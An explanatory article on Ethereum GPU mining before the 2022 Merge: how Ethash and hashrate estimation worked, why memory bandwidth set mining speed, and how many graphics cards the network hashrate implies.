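# Ethereum GPU mining before the 2022 Merge as a census of consumer graphics computing

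## What Ethereum mining was and why it ran on graphics cards

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger of accounts, payments and small programs. Thousands of computers hold identical copies of it, and it has no central operator. Its currency, ether (ETH), is the second largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin. From July 2015 until September 2022, the network paid people called miners to keep the ledger in order. Most of them did the work on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on the cards that people buy to play video games. Anyone with a suitable card could join. The ledger permanently records how much work the miners were doing, so it provides a running measurement of graphics computing over those seven years, much of it in homes, garages and small warehouses that no survey reached.

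### What a miner did

A ledger without an operator needs a way to settle which transaction came first, or an owner could spend the same coin twice. Ethereum took its method, called proof of work, from Bitcoin. Computers competed to find a number that passed a test, and the first to find one added the next block of transactions to the ledger and collected a payment.

*Mining*, a historical page on Ethereum's official website, describes the steps. A miner's computer gathered several dozen or several hundred transactions that users had broadcast into a block, choosing those that would earn the most in fees, and checked that each was valid. It then made repeated guesses. Each guess combined the block's contents with a trial number, called the nonce, and ran them through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that can't be predicted without doing the calculation. If the result fell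 below a target, the miner won and sent the block to the rest of the network. By 2021, the network as a whole needed about eight thousand trillion attempts to find a winning guess, which other computers could then check with almost no effort.

This search takes no skill, so a machine with twice the hashrate, the number of guesses per second, wins twice as often. One card's hashrate is in the tens of millions (MH/s), and the whole Ethereum network's was in the hundreds of trillions (TH/s).

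The protocol adjusted the target to keep blocks coming at a steady pace, usually about one every 13 seconds, according to McDonald (2021) in *Ethereum Emissions*, a study of the network's energy use. That makes about 6,650 blocks a day, regardless of how many machines took part. In the last years of mining, the finder of a block received 2 ETH plus part of the transaction fees, according to Ethereum's own explainer, *Proof-of-work (PoW)*, so the network issued roughly 13,300 ETH a day in block rewards. New miners reduced everyone else's share of that sum without increasing the total. Running a card was profitable if its share of the day's ether sold for more than the cost of its electricity, so whenever the price of ether rose, mining became profitable on some older cards or in some places with more expensive electricity.

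### Rigs and pools

A gamer could mine with the card already in the PC, and McDonald found that many of the mining computers on the network, called workers, ran only one or two GPUs. Most of the hashrate, though, came from workers with closer to six. These larger machines, called rigs, combined a cheap motherboard and processor with a large power supply and a row of graphics cards. Putting several cards in one machine saved both parts and power. By McDonald's figures, a purpose-built rig could use as little as 20 watts for everything except its cards, while six typical cards used about 726 watts. An ordinary desktop with one efficient card might draw 178 watts at the wall, though the card needed only 78. Besides the hardware, miners had to pay for electricity, often for ventilation and wiring, and usually for membership of a pool.

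Miners joined pools because rewards from mining alone came at random and, for small miners, rarely. The RTX 3070, a popular gaming card that Nvidia released in 2020, managed about 60 MH/s. On 20 May 2021 the whole network ran at about 643 TH/s, so one such card made roughly one in every 10.7 million guesses. At 13 seconds a block, its owner would have waited 4.4 years on average for a first reward, and the owner of a six-card rig about nine months.

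A mining pool combines many miners' work and shares out the rewards. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum and led its design, explained in *On Mining* (2014) how a pool can pay members according to their work. The pool sets each member an easier target than the network's. Guesses that pass only the easier test are worthless to the network, but they arrive often and a miner cannot fake them, so the pool can count them to estimate each member's work. Members receive small, steady payments, less a fee, instead of rare large rewards.

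### Why Bitcoin left ordinary hardware behind

Bitcoin's first miners used the central processors (CPUs) of their desktops. Mining software for GPUs arrived in 2010 and ran 10 to 100 times faster, and by Buterin's account it made CPU mining unprofitable within months. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips built for one task, followed in 2013. They were another 10 to 100 times faster and replaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining.

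That second jump was so large because Bitcoin's hash function is a fixed sequence of additions, rotations and logical operations. According to *EIP-1057*, one of the Ethereum Improvement Proposals through which developers suggest changes to the protocol, for each operation a general-purpose chip has to fetch and decode an instruction, read the data, carry out the instruction and write the result back. An ASIC has the sequence built into its circuits and needs only a handful of transistors per operation. The proposal puts the potential gain from using an ASIC for Bitcoin's function at about a thousandfold.

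Buterin wrote *On Mining* in June 2014, just after a single Bitcoin pool, GHash.io, had briefly passed half of that network's hashrate. Anyone who controls more than half can shut out other miners and reverse their own past payments. Miners can leave a pool, as members of GHash.io did, and Buterin was more worried about the factories that made mining machines. In Shenzhen he had seen one building that, by his estimate, produced over a quarter of all new Bitcoin hashrate, and he saw little to stop a manufacturer from keeping its machines and mining with them. CPU production is just as concentrated, but Intel and AMD don't control what their customers run.

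Ethereum's designers therefore wanted mining to suit hardware that people already had. The network's formal specification, the Yellow Paper (quoted in *EIP-1057*), states that mining should be "as accessible as possible to as many people as possible" and should give large investors no more than a proportional return.

Buterin argued that this might work even if somebody built a better chip, because people who already own a computer pay only for electricity (E), while a newcomer with special hardware pays for the hardware as well (H + E). The existing owners can keep mining at a profit as long as the special chip's advantage is smaller than (H + E)/E. *Green NFTs* (2022), a study of emissions from digital art, took as its typical mining card the AMD RX 590, with an average price of $650 and a draw of 163 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of mining on it costs $143 in electricity.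 Taking the card's price as H, the ratio is about 3.3 over two years and 1.9 over five. A thousandfold advantage would far exceed both ratios, but a twofold advantage falls between them, so whether existing owners could still profit would depend on the period considered.

### Why graphics cards in particular

Ethereum mining was not originally meant for graphics cards. In May 2014, Buterin's *Long-Range Attacks* still described an algorithm meant to suit CPUs, in which miners would run random programs taken from the blockchain. An earlier design, Dagger, tried to make mining depend on a large amount of memory, but failed because many parallel processes could share the same 128 megabytes.

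Ethash, the algorithm Ethereum launched with, returned to relying on memory. Each card had to hold a table of pseudo-random data, the DAG, which grew to several gigabytes, and every guess required reads from scattered places in it. The official page *Mining algorithms* explains that the electronics industry had already spent billions of dollars improving memory chips, so off-the-shelf memory was probably close to the best available and would leave ASIC designers little to improve. *EIP-1057* puts the potential ASIC advantage on Ethash at only about twofold, since a custom chip still needs the same external memory and can save only on the parts of a GPU that mining leaves idle.

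When mining speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to its memory, a graphics card is faster than anything else in a household. The RTX 3070 has a bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second, compared with 51 for a desktop CPU of the same period with two channels of standard DDR4-3200 memory.

Ethash was only partly resistant to ASICs, and a few manufacturers sold machines built to mine it, such as Bitmain's Antminer E3. *EIP-1057*, which proposed a replacement algorithm less favorable to ASICs, warned that these machines might account for as much as 40% of the network. Ethereum never adopted the proposed algorithm. Looking back over the whole period, McDonald describes a network that ran mainly on GPUs, with some ASICs.

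### Units for measuring a card

Memory bandwidth determines how well a card mines, but people usually quote a card's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it can do per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Manufacturers normally state a gaming card's speed in FP32, which is arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. The RTX 3070 has 5,888 arithmetic units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At 1.725 billion ticks a second, that makes 20.3 trillion FLOP/s. Mining used very little of this capacity, so converting a hashrate into FLOP/s requires identifying the cards and looking up their arithmetic speed.

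H100 equivalents express computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, the 2022 data-centre chip that became a common yardstick for AI. Nvidia rates the fastest version at 67 trillion FP32 FLOP/s, with memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second. An RTX 3070 is therefore equivalent to 0.30 of an H100 by FP32 arithmetic and 0.13 by bandwidth, and to even less by the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI models mostly use. This makes a total in H100 equivalents hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

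### From launch to the Merge

Ethereum's live network launched on 30 July 2015, according to the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the protocol. The first mining boom came two years later. In 2022 the SEC, the US markets regulator, settled charges against Nvidia over two consecutive quarters of its fiscal year 2018, roughly May to October 2017. The SEC found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors that mining was a significant part of the growth in its gaming GPU sales.

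Ethereum cut its block reward from 5 ETH to 3 in October 2017, according to The Block's *A brief history of Ethereum's upgrade roadmap*, but the mining boom continued. Fortune (2018) reported that Nvidia sold $289 million of products to cryptocurrency miners in one quarter early that year. Then coin prices fell. Nvidia had expected about $100 million from mining-specific products in the following quarter but took in $18 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's outlook on cryptocurrency GPU sales is great news for gamers*. These figures show the rise and fall of mining demand better than its size, because they could easily omit gaming cards that miners bought in shops. Another upgrade cut the reward to 2 ETH in 2019.

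The second boom began in late 2020. *Green NFTs* found that the average price of the RX 590, then two years old, rose from $450 to $850 after November 2020. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least a tenth of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. McDonald estimates that the network's power use peaked at about 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022.

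Miners knew that the payments would stop. Ethereum's developers had long treated proof of work as temporary, and the protocol contained a "difficulty bomb", a scheduled rise in difficulty that would eventually make mining impractical and push the network to its successor. *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)*, the official record by Nixo, lists three upgrades that postponed the bomb, first to December 2021, then to June 2022 and then to September 2022. Somebody who bought a card in the middle of 2021 could not know when mining would end. On 15 September 2022, at block 15,537,393, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which participants put up ether as a deposit instead of doing computations. This switch, called the Merge, ended mining on Ethereum.

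### The hashrate as a census

Buterin's *Ethereum Whitepaper* describes proof of work as a way to let anyone participate without keeping a list of members, because each participant's weight in the system is proportional to the computing power it brings. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could join Ethereum at any time without registering. Miners could not inflate the total by lying, since only real guesses find blocks. Ethereum recorded the difficulty of the work in each of more than 15 million blocks, so the network's total computing power can be inferred from difficulty and block times. This is not a direct reading of any machine, but anyone can repeat the inference for any day in those seven years.

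In that sense the hashrate works as a census of graphics cards, but a very incomplete one, because it misses every card whose owner did not mine. Some owners had never heard of mining, or did not want the noise and heat. Others paid too much for electricity, or had a card with too little memory to hold the DAG. According to *Mining*, the average computer was unlikely to earn back its costs. The hashrate alone cannot show how many cards were left out, so even after subtracting the ASICs it gives only a lower bound on consumer graphics computing.

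Mining payments led people to buy cards, so the mining record isn't a sample of the cards they already owned either. A six-card rig may never have run a game. The record also leaves out cards that mined other coins. A week before the Merge, Kiffer and colleagues recorded about 50 TH/s on Ethereum Classic, which had split from Ethereum in 2016, compared with 874 TH/s on Ethereum. Because the record counts work rather than machines, a gaming PC that mined for eight hours each night appears in the daily average as a third of a card.

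## What the network hashrate measured

Nobody metered Ethereum's hashrate. Only finished blocks reached the ledger, and as McDonald notes, the network's speed has to be estimated from their difficulty. Every published figure is the result of a division:

hashrate = difficulty ÷ block time

The difficulty of a block is the average number of guesses miners need to find it. Ethash turns each guess into a number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶, and the guess wins if that number is below 2²⁵⁶ divided by the difficulty. So if blocks of difficulty D arrive every T seconds, miners are making about D/T guesses per second.

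### A worked example

The hashrate can be estimated from data on Etherscan, a website where anyone can look up Ethereum's blocks and payments. According to Etherscan's *Block #15487534*, a miner in the Ethermine pool found that block on 7 September 2022, eight days before the Merge. Its difficulty was about 12.3 thousand trillion, and it took 11 seconds. Dividing the difficulty by the time gives 1,118 TH/s, which is far too high because the block happened to come quickly. If it had taken 30 seconds, the same calculation would have given 410 TH/s.

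A usable estimate needs many blocks. Etherscan also lists a running total of the difficulty of all blocks since launch. Etherscan's *Block #15491563* describes a block from later the same day, 4,029 blocks and 56,048 seconds after the first. Between the two, the running total rose by 4.939 × 10¹⁹:

4.939 × 10¹⁹ guesses ÷ 56,048 seconds = 8.81 × 10¹⁴ guesses per second, or 881 TH/s

Because blocks arrive at random, this result has a typical error of about one divided by the square root of the number of blocks, here 1.6%, or 14 TH/s. Ethereum's fast blocks made its daily hashrate record unusually precise, with an error of a little over 1%. The error for a single hour is about 6%. Bitcoin finds only about 144 blocks a day, so its daily figures have an error of around 8%. As an example of how much this can matter, Neumueller's *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* puts the fall in Bitcoin's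 hashrate after China banned mining in 2021 at 71.1% using daily figures but 53.1% using a seven-day average.

### Choosing the block time

According to Kiffer and colleagues, popular mining websites generally divide the difficulty by the expected block time instead of the actual one. The two methods agree while the hashrate is steady but differ when many machines join or leave at once, because the difficulty takes time to adjust. To follow miners from hour to hour around the Merge, Kiffer and colleagues added up the difficulty of all blocks in the previous 3,600 seconds and divided by 3,600.

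The difficulty bomb also lengthened block times. In *Blocks per week as an indicator of the difficulty bomb*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, one participant expected blocks to take 15 seconds by mid-June 2022 and 16 seconds by early July. At those block times, a hashrate estimate based on 13-second blocks would have been 15 to 23% too high.

Assuming a block time also distorts the estimate for the last hours of mining. Etherscan's *Block #15536721* and *Block #15537393*, the final mined block, are 672 blocks and 9,801 seconds apart, or 14.6 seconds per block. Total difficulty rose by 7.416 × 10¹⁸ between them, which gives a hashrate of 757 TH/s. Assuming 13 seconds per block would have given 849 TH/s. The drop from 881 to 757 TH/s is several times larger than the error from luck, so a good part of the fleet had already stopped or moved to other coins before the payments ended.

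Even with the actual block time, the calculation slightly underestimates the hashrate. Two miners sometimes found valid blocks at almost the same moment, and only one block could join the chain. The network paid a reduced reward for many of the losing blocks, known as uncles, but the running total of difficulty leaves out the work miners did to find them.

A hashrate chart can also keep showing a number after mining has ended. CoinWarz's *Ethereum Hashrate Chart*, which derives its figures from difficulty and block time, still displayed 390 MH/s at block 22,092,271, more than six million blocks after the Merge, when the network stopped accepting mined blocks. That hashrate would take six or seven RTX 3070s to produce.

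### How far the published series differ

Websites handle block times, averaging and uncles differently, so their figures for the same day differ. McDonald compared Etherscan with CoinWarz and found that CoinWarz was 4 to 5% lower before 2018, roughly equal from 2018 to mid-2019, and 5 to 8% higher after that. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Hashrate Reaches All-Time High* (2021) gives 632.8 TH/s from Etherscan and 604.5 TH/s from OKLink for 19 May 2021.

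The fall in hashrate after China's ban is a good test because several outlets reported its start and end, each using a different data series. ForkLog's *Ethereum hash rate hits an all-time high* used Etherscan, CryptoPotato used BitInfoCharts, and Neumueller used the series behind the University of Cambridge's estimates of Ethereum's electricity use.

| Series | Peak, May 2021 (TH/s) | Low, summer 2021 (TH/s) | Fall | Reported by |
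|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etherscan | 643.8 | 479 | 25.6% | ForkLog |
| Cambridge | 611.0 | 455.4 | 25.5% | Neumueller |
| BitInfoCharts | 585.5 | 434.3 | 25.8% | CryptoPotato |

The peaks differ by up to 9%, but the falls are almost identical. Each series seems to have a steady bias, which cancels out when comparing two dates within the series but not when estimating the number of cards. If CoinWarz was 5 to 8% above Etherscan in May 2021, as McDonald's comparison suggests, the highest of these series was 15 to 19% above the lowest. Any card count based on them has at least that much uncertainty, even before considering which cards were in use.

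### The series from 2015 to 2022

On launch day, 30 July 2015, the network averaged 11.5 GH/s, according to Etherscan's *Ethereum Network Hash Rate Chart*. About 190 RTX 3070s could have matched that rate. The highest daily average on the same chart, 1,126.7 TH/s on 13 May 2022, is nearly 100,000 times as high.

Growth between those dates was uneven. The first boom peaked at 295.9 TH/s on 9 August 2018, according to CriptoNoticias (2019), and by 17 March 2019 the hashrate was down to 150.8 TH/s. It may have gone lower, since CryptoPotato puts the total fall during the slump in coin prices at 57%, which would mean a low of about 127 TH/s if measured from the August peak. Neumueller found that Bitcoin's hashrate had returned to its earlier peak by mid-2019, while Ethereum's took until October 2020.

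Roughly half of the hashrate therefore disappeared within months, but it is very unlikely that half of the cards disappeared too. Owners switched them off, sold them to gamers or used them to mine other coins. A low hashrate means that fewer cards were mining Ethereum, but it is only weak evidence of how many existed. A peak is more informative because all of that hardware had to be running at once.

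The second climb was much steeper. The Block's *Ethereum's mining difficulty and hashrate touch new all-time highs. Here's why* reported a hashrate of 285 TH/s and a difficulty of 3,615 trillion in late 2020, when ether cost around $600. The two figures come from different websites and imply a block time of 12.7 seconds. On Etherscan, 285 TH/s would not have been a record, because the 2018 peak was higher. By 20 May 2021 the hashrate had more than doubled, to 643 TH/s. It fell over the summer and passed that level again in September. The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021) put it at 747 TH/s on 2 November.

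The hashrate fell again after its May 2022 peak as the Merge approached. Kiffer and colleagues recorded 874 TH/s on 7 September, which they put at 18.6% below the all-time high. That implies a peak of about 1,074 TH/s in the series they used, 5% less than Etherscan's. The Cambridge series has 906 TH/s for 8 September. These two estimates and the 881 TH/s worked out above, all for 7 or 8 September, are within 4% of one another.

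### Inside one Ethash guess

A hashrate is the number of guesses made per second, so how well it measures hardware depends on what each guess required. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, a version of the specification written as working code, sets out every step. The first three steps prepare the data once per epoch, which is 30,000 blocks, or about four and a half days.

1. **Seed.** The program starts with 32 bytes of zeros and applies a standard hash function, Keccak-256, once for every epoch since launch. The result is the same for everyone.
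2. **Cache.** From the seed, the program fills a table of 64-byte items, each of them the hash of the one before. It then goes through the table three times, replacing every item with a hash of two others, one of which depends on the contents of the item itself. The cache was 16 MiB in the first epoch and about 81 MiB in the last. (A MiB is 2²⁰ bytes, slightly over a million, and a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes.)
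3. **DAG.** The program computes a far larger table, also of 64-byte items. Each item mixes together 256 items from the cache, chosen pseudo-randomly.

For each nonce it tries, the miner's card hashes the nonce together with a hash of the block's contents to produce 64 bytes. It repeats these 64 bytes to form a 128-byte block of working data called the mix. It then uses the mix to calculate a position in the DAG, reads the 128 bytes stored there, and blends them into the mix with multiplications and bitwise operations. The changed mix determines the next position. After 64 reads, the card compresses the mix to 32 bytes, hashes it one last time, and compares the result with the target.

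Checking a guess takes much less memory than making millions of them. A computer that only verifies blocks can keep the small cache and rebuild the DAG items it needs. A guess uses 128 of these items (two for each of the 64 reads), and each takes 256 reads from the cache to rebuild, so a single check takes 32,768 small reads. That is very little work for one block, but a miner who worked this way would have to read 256 times as much data for every guess and do much more hashing, so it made sense to keep the whole DAG on the card.

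### Why bandwidth set the speed

The 64 reads have to happen in order, because the location of each read depends on the result of the previous one. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, which describes an Ethash miner for the company's reprogrammable chips, points out that this makes any single guess slow. If a read takes half a microsecond, a plausible delay for graphics memory under load, one guess takes at least 32 microseconds. A card that made one guess at a time would then manage about 31,000 guesses per second, compared with 60 million for an RTX 3070.

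Mining hardware works on many guesses at once so that memory delays don't hold it up. Xilinx's design requests the first read for a whole batch of independent guesses, then the second read for all of them, and so on through the 64 rounds. It also spreads the DAG over 32 memory channels so that requests don't queue up at one of them. A graphics card gets a similar effect by keeping tens of thousands of threads in progress and switching to another whenever one is waiting for data. On the figures above, an RTX 3070 needs only about 1,900 guesses under way to reach 60 MH/s. With enough guesses under way, the card is limited by how many bytes per second its memory can deliver, rather than by the delay on each read.

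The number of bytes is fixed by the algorithm:

64 reads × 128 bytes = 8,192 bytes per guess

A card mining at 1 MH/s reads 8.19 gigabytes per second from memory. On-chip caches could barely reduce this, because the table being read grew to more than 5 gigabytes, while the RTX 3070, for example, has 4 megabytes of cache. The reads are at random positions, so fewer than one in a thousand would find its data already on the chip.

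### A test on four cards

If this is right, dividing a card's memory bandwidth by 8,192 bytes should give an upper limit close to its mining speed. The table below shows this calculation for four popular cards. The fourth column lists rounded speeds typical of those miners reported after tuning their cards, though individual cards varied by several percent.

| Card | Rated bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (MH/s) | Typical tuned speed (MH/s) | Speed ÷ ceiling |
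|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 580 (8 GB) | 256 | 31.3 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 | 448 | 54.7 | 60 | 1.10 |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 (10 GB) | 760 | 92.8 | 98 | 1.06 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 936 | 114.3 | 121 | 1.06 |

The fit is close over a fourfold range of speeds, but three of the cards seem to exceed a limit that should be absolute. This is because miners overclocked the memory, running it faster than the manufacturer's setting. The RTX 3070's memory is rated at 14 gigabits per second on each data line, and miners commonly ran it at about 16. That raises its bandwidth to 512 GB/s and its limit to 62.5 MH/s, so its typical speed of 60 MH/s is 96% of the limit. Overclocking the RTX 3080 and 3090 by 10% raises their limits to about 102 and 126 MH/s, and their typical speeds are also 96% of the new limits.

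The RX 580 gained more from changes to its memory timings, the short pauses that memory chips need when reads jump from place to place, as they constantly do in Ethash. AMD's factory timings were cautious, and unmodified cards often reached only 20 to 25 MH/s. Owners rewrote the timings in the card's firmware, and usually overclocked the memory too, to reach around 30 MH/s.

McDonald's data allow a check that doesn't rely on the best-tuned cards. For an RTX 3090, he uses a power draw of 280 watts and an efficiency of 0.38 MH/s per watt, which imply 106 MH/s, or 93% of the ceiling at the rated bandwidth. He also warns that user benchmarks vary widely for the same model, and that newer mining software was sometimes faster on the same hardware. A hashrate can therefore rise without anyone buying a card.

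Arithmetic speed made almost no difference to mining speed. The RTX 3060 Ti has the same 448 GB/s of bandwidth as the RTX 3070 but a fifth less arithmetic capacity, 16.2 against 20.3 trillion FLOP/s, and the two mined at practically the same speed. *EIP-1057* describes Ethash's computation on each piece of data as minimal. The specification requires 2,048 multiplications per guess in the main loop, one for every four bytes read, plus some bitwise operations and hashing. All of this is whole-number arithmetic, so Ethash mining uses no floating-point operations.

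### Seven exabytes per second

Multiplying the whole network's hashrate by the bytes per guess gives the rate at which the fleet was reading memory. For the week before the Merge:

874 × 10¹² guesses per second × 8,192 bytes = 7.16 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second

The network's memory traffic was about 7.2 exabytes (7.2 billion gigabytes) per second, and 9.2 exabytes per second at the peak Etherscan recorded in May 2022. All of this traffic moved between chips and their own memory inside individual machines.

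The network hashrate measured memory bandwidth fairly accurately. Converting hashrate to bandwidth requires no assumption about which cards people owned, because an old RX 580 and a new RTX 3090 both read 8,192 bytes per guess. The conversion also holds for ASICs that stored the DAG. The main uncertainty is that the hashrate series differ by a few percent. Comparing the total with manufacturers' specifications requires an adjustment, because overclocked cards delivered perhaps 5 to 10% more than their rated bandwidth.

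The network hashrate reflected arithmetic capacity only because cards with faster memory usually have faster processors too. That relationship is loose, as the RTX 3060 Ti shows, and it differs between manufacturers and generations. The blockchain does not record which cards miners used.

### The memory floor

A card also needed enough memory to hold the DAG, and the requirement kept rising. The table began at 1 GiB and grew by 8 MiB per epoch:

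DAG size = 1 GiB + 8 MiB × (block number ÷ 30,000, rounded down)

(The true size is a few bytes or kilobytes smaller, because the specification requires a prime number of rows to avoid repeating patterns.) This determines when the DAG passed each whole GiB.

| DAG size | Epoch | Block | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GiB | 0 | 0 | July 2015 |
| 2 GiB | 128 | 3,840,000 | June 2017 |
| 3 GiB | 256 | 7,680,000 | Spring 2019 |
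| 4 GiB | 384 | 11,520,000 | End of 2020 |
| 5 GiB | 512 | 15,360,000 | August 2022 |

The last mined block fell in epoch 517, when the DAG was 5.04 GiB.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates the network's electricity use with a model that excludes any device with less memory than the DAG, even if mining on it would otherwise be profitable. In practice, many cards reached their limit somewhat earlier because the operating system and display used part of the memory. McDonald notes that a card's hashrate could drop as it approached the limit.

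The threshold at the end of 2020 mattered most because many cheaper gaming cards had 4 GB of memory. AMD sold the RX 580 in 4 GB and 8 GB versions with the same processor, but from 2021 only the 8 GB version could mine Ethereum normally. The 4 GB version disappeared from the record, although it still worked well for games. Some owners switched these cards to mining Ethereum Classic, which had shrunk its own table by doubling the length of its epochs in late 2020.

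The published figures show no dip at that date. Ether's price was rising so fast that new and reactivated cards more than replaced those that dropped out, and the hashrate rose from 285 TH/s in late 2020 to 643 TH/s the following May. The growth in those months therefore understates how much hardware joined the network. Cards with 6 GB never faced the same cutoff because, at 13 seconds a block, the DAG would not have reached 6 GiB until about March 2024, a year and a half after the Merge.

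## From hashrate to a number of cards

Counting the cards behind the hashrate takes one more number, the speed of the average card:

number of cards = network hashrate ÷ average hashrate per card

In the week before the Merge, the network ran at 874 TH/s, or 874 million MH/s. The table divides this by three possible average speeds per card, each close to the speed of a real card.

| Average per card | Card of about that speed | Number of cards |
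|---|---|---|
| 100 MH/s | RTX 3080 | 8.7 million |
| 60 MH/s | RTX 3070 | 14.6 million |
| 30 MH/s | RX 580 | 29.1 million |

The speeds of individual models are well established. Users who submitted results to Kryptex's *Overclocking Database* got 98.5 MH/s from a tuned RTX 3080 and 33.5 MH/s from an RX 580, and Kryptex also lists an RTX 3070 at 62 MH/s. Almost all of the threefold spread in the table comes from not knowing which cards people were running.

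The count depends mostly on how many old, cheap cards were still mining, because slow cards make up a larger share of the cards than of the hashrate. If RTX 3080s and RX 580s had each supplied half of the 874 TH/s, there would have been 4.4 million RTX 3080s and 14.6 million RX 580s. About three quarters of the cards would have been RX 580s, and the average speed would have been 46 MH/s. Using the midpoint of the two speeds, 65 MH/s, would give 13.4 million cards instead of 18.9 million.

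### Why slow cards kept mining

Ethereum mining income could still cover the electricity cost of running cards such as the RX 580 shortly before the Merge. *The Merge* (2022), a study of the switch to proof of stake by the Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute (CCRI), puts the income of all Ethereum miners at about $22.2 million for one day in early September 2022, or 2.5 cents for each MH/s. ChainCatcher's *Ethereum miners before the "Merge"* describes a rig with eight RX 580s that ran at 240 MH/s and drew 1,200 watts. At that rate, the rig would have earned $6.10 a day and used $2.88 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would have broken even on electricity at about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour.

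In a later article on Ethereum's emissions, Neumueller compared electricity costs with mining revenue from 2015 to 2022 and found that costs never exceeded revenue for the network as a whole. Bitcoin miners had thinner margins, and their electricity costs sometimes exceeded revenue in 2020. An Ethereum miner with a paid-off RX 580 had no reason to switch it off just because faster cards existed.

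Some of the slow cards were in very large farms. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* reported that the cloud mining company Genesis Mining had won back 485,000 AMD RX 470s from a hosting partner in China after a court case. Their combined hashrate was 14.5 TH/s, an average of 30 MH/s each. New cards could be slow too. Kryptex lists the RX 6600 XT, which AMD released in 2021, at 32 MH/s.

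### Evidence on the mix of cards

McDonald looked for evidence of the hardware mix in two places. One was Nanopool, a mining pool that published the names its members gave their workers. On five days in October and November 2021, he collected about 200,000 names a day. Most were meaningless, but some owners had named their machines after the cards inside, as in "moneta_3060Ti_1". McDonald searched the names for 28 hardware terms and identified the hardware of 5,992 active workers on an average day. These workers used a wide mix of old and new cards.

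Together these workers ran at 2.39 TH/s, about 0.3% of the network's hashrate at the time. McDonald suspects that small operations are overrepresented among them, because large farms are less likely to reveal their hardware.

The maker of HiveOS, a program for running and monitoring mining rigs, published statistics on its users' cards. On 15 November 2021, 55% of the cards were from Nvidia and the rest were from AMD. The RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia cards, or about 9% of all cards on HiveOS. The 8 GB RX 580 made up 33% of the AMD cards, or about 15% of the total.

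These two shares rule out some averages. At 60 and 30 MH/s, the two models contribute about 10 MH/s to the overall average. For the whole HiveOS fleet to average 100 MH/s, the remaining 76% of cards would have to average 119 MH/s, so practically all of them would have to be RTX 3090s. An average of 60 MH/s would require the rest to average 66 MH/s, which is faster than an RTX 3070 and hard to reconcile with the many older models on both lists. An average of 30 MH/s would require the rest to average only 26 MH/s, which is too low for a fleet that also included many RTX 3080s and 3060 Tis.

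HiveOS users weren't a random sample either, and McDonald notes that the biggest and fastest farms may have used other software. But HiveOS counted cards, while most other data sources counted workers or hashrate. *Ethereum (Proof of Work)*, by the carbon footprint group Return Protocol, divides the daily network hashrate by the average speed of a card, weighted by each model's popularity on HiveOS. It then uses the resulting number of GPUs to help estimate energy use.

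### McDonald's energy model

Researchers put far more work into estimating Ethereum's electricity use than into counting its cards. Dividing their estimates of total power by the power of one card gives another count.

McDonald calculated the network's power as follows:

power = (hashrate × rig overhead × site overhead × grid loss) ÷ (card efficiency × power supply efficiency)

Card efficiency is the hashrate a card delivers per watt. McDonald estimated it from over 500 published benchmarks, assuming that people mostly benchmark popular and profitable hardware. He also included 18 medians from a website with more than 9,000 user submissions. His trend line rises from 0.17 MH/s per watt at Ethereum's launch to 0.48 at the Merge. Typical hardware was about 0.08 above or below the line, and he used that spread for his low and high estimates.

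The other factors account for electricity that never reached a graphics card. In McDonald's best estimate, the rest of the rig added 3%, cooling and other site equipment added 10%, and losses on the grid added 6%, while power supplies delivered 90% of the electricity they drew. Together, these figures imply that power stations had to generate 1.33 watts for every watt a card used.

The model's peak is 3.3 gigawatts (GW) on 13 May 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6 GW. Removing the overheads leaves the power of the cards alone. The median card in the user-submitted benchmarks drew 109 watts, so:

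3.3 GW ÷ 1.33 = 2.47 GW

2.47 GW ÷ 109 W = 22.7 million cards

The same steps, using each estimate's own overheads, give 18.7 million cards for McDonald's low estimate and 24.8 million for his high one. This range is much narrower than the power range of 2.3 to 4.6 GW because much of the difference in power comes from overheads.

The count was lower by the time of the Merge. According to Neumueller, McDonald's model gives an annual rate of 21.42 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 14 September 2022. This is equivalent to 2.45 GW in total, of which 1.83 GW went to the cards, and corresponds to 16.8 million cards.

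### How much the electricity check adds

The electricity check relies on the same hashrate as the original count. McDonald calculated power by dividing the hashrate by the efficiency, so dividing that power by the watts per card is the same as dividing the hashrate by an average card speed, equal to efficiency times watts. At the Merge that speed was 0.48 MH/s per watt × 109 watts, or 52 MH/s per card. The check is therefore an argument that the average card ran at about 50 MH/s, and it depends on both the efficiency and the watts per card.

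McDonald warns that cards may report 15% less power than they use. If so, the benchmarks overstate efficiency and understate watts per card by the same factor, so the two errors cancel when multiplied to get hashrate per card.

The 109-watt figure is a bigger problem. McDonald uses 280 watts for an RTX 3090 and 70 watts for a GTX 1660 Ti, a cheap card from 2019, although the two are similarly efficient. The 1.83 GW that cards were using at the Merge could have run 6.5 million RTX 3090s or 26 million GTX 1660 Tis. So even a fairly accurate energy estimate can leave the number of cards uncertain by a factor of four.

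The median power draw also comes from a list of benchmarks that weights each model by the number of users who submitted results for it. Estimating the number of cards requires the mean for cards in use, which is probably higher than the median because RTX 3080s and 3090s draw two or three times as much power as the typical card. With a mean of 130 watts and the same efficiency, the estimate at the Merge would fall from 16.8 million cards to 14.1 million.

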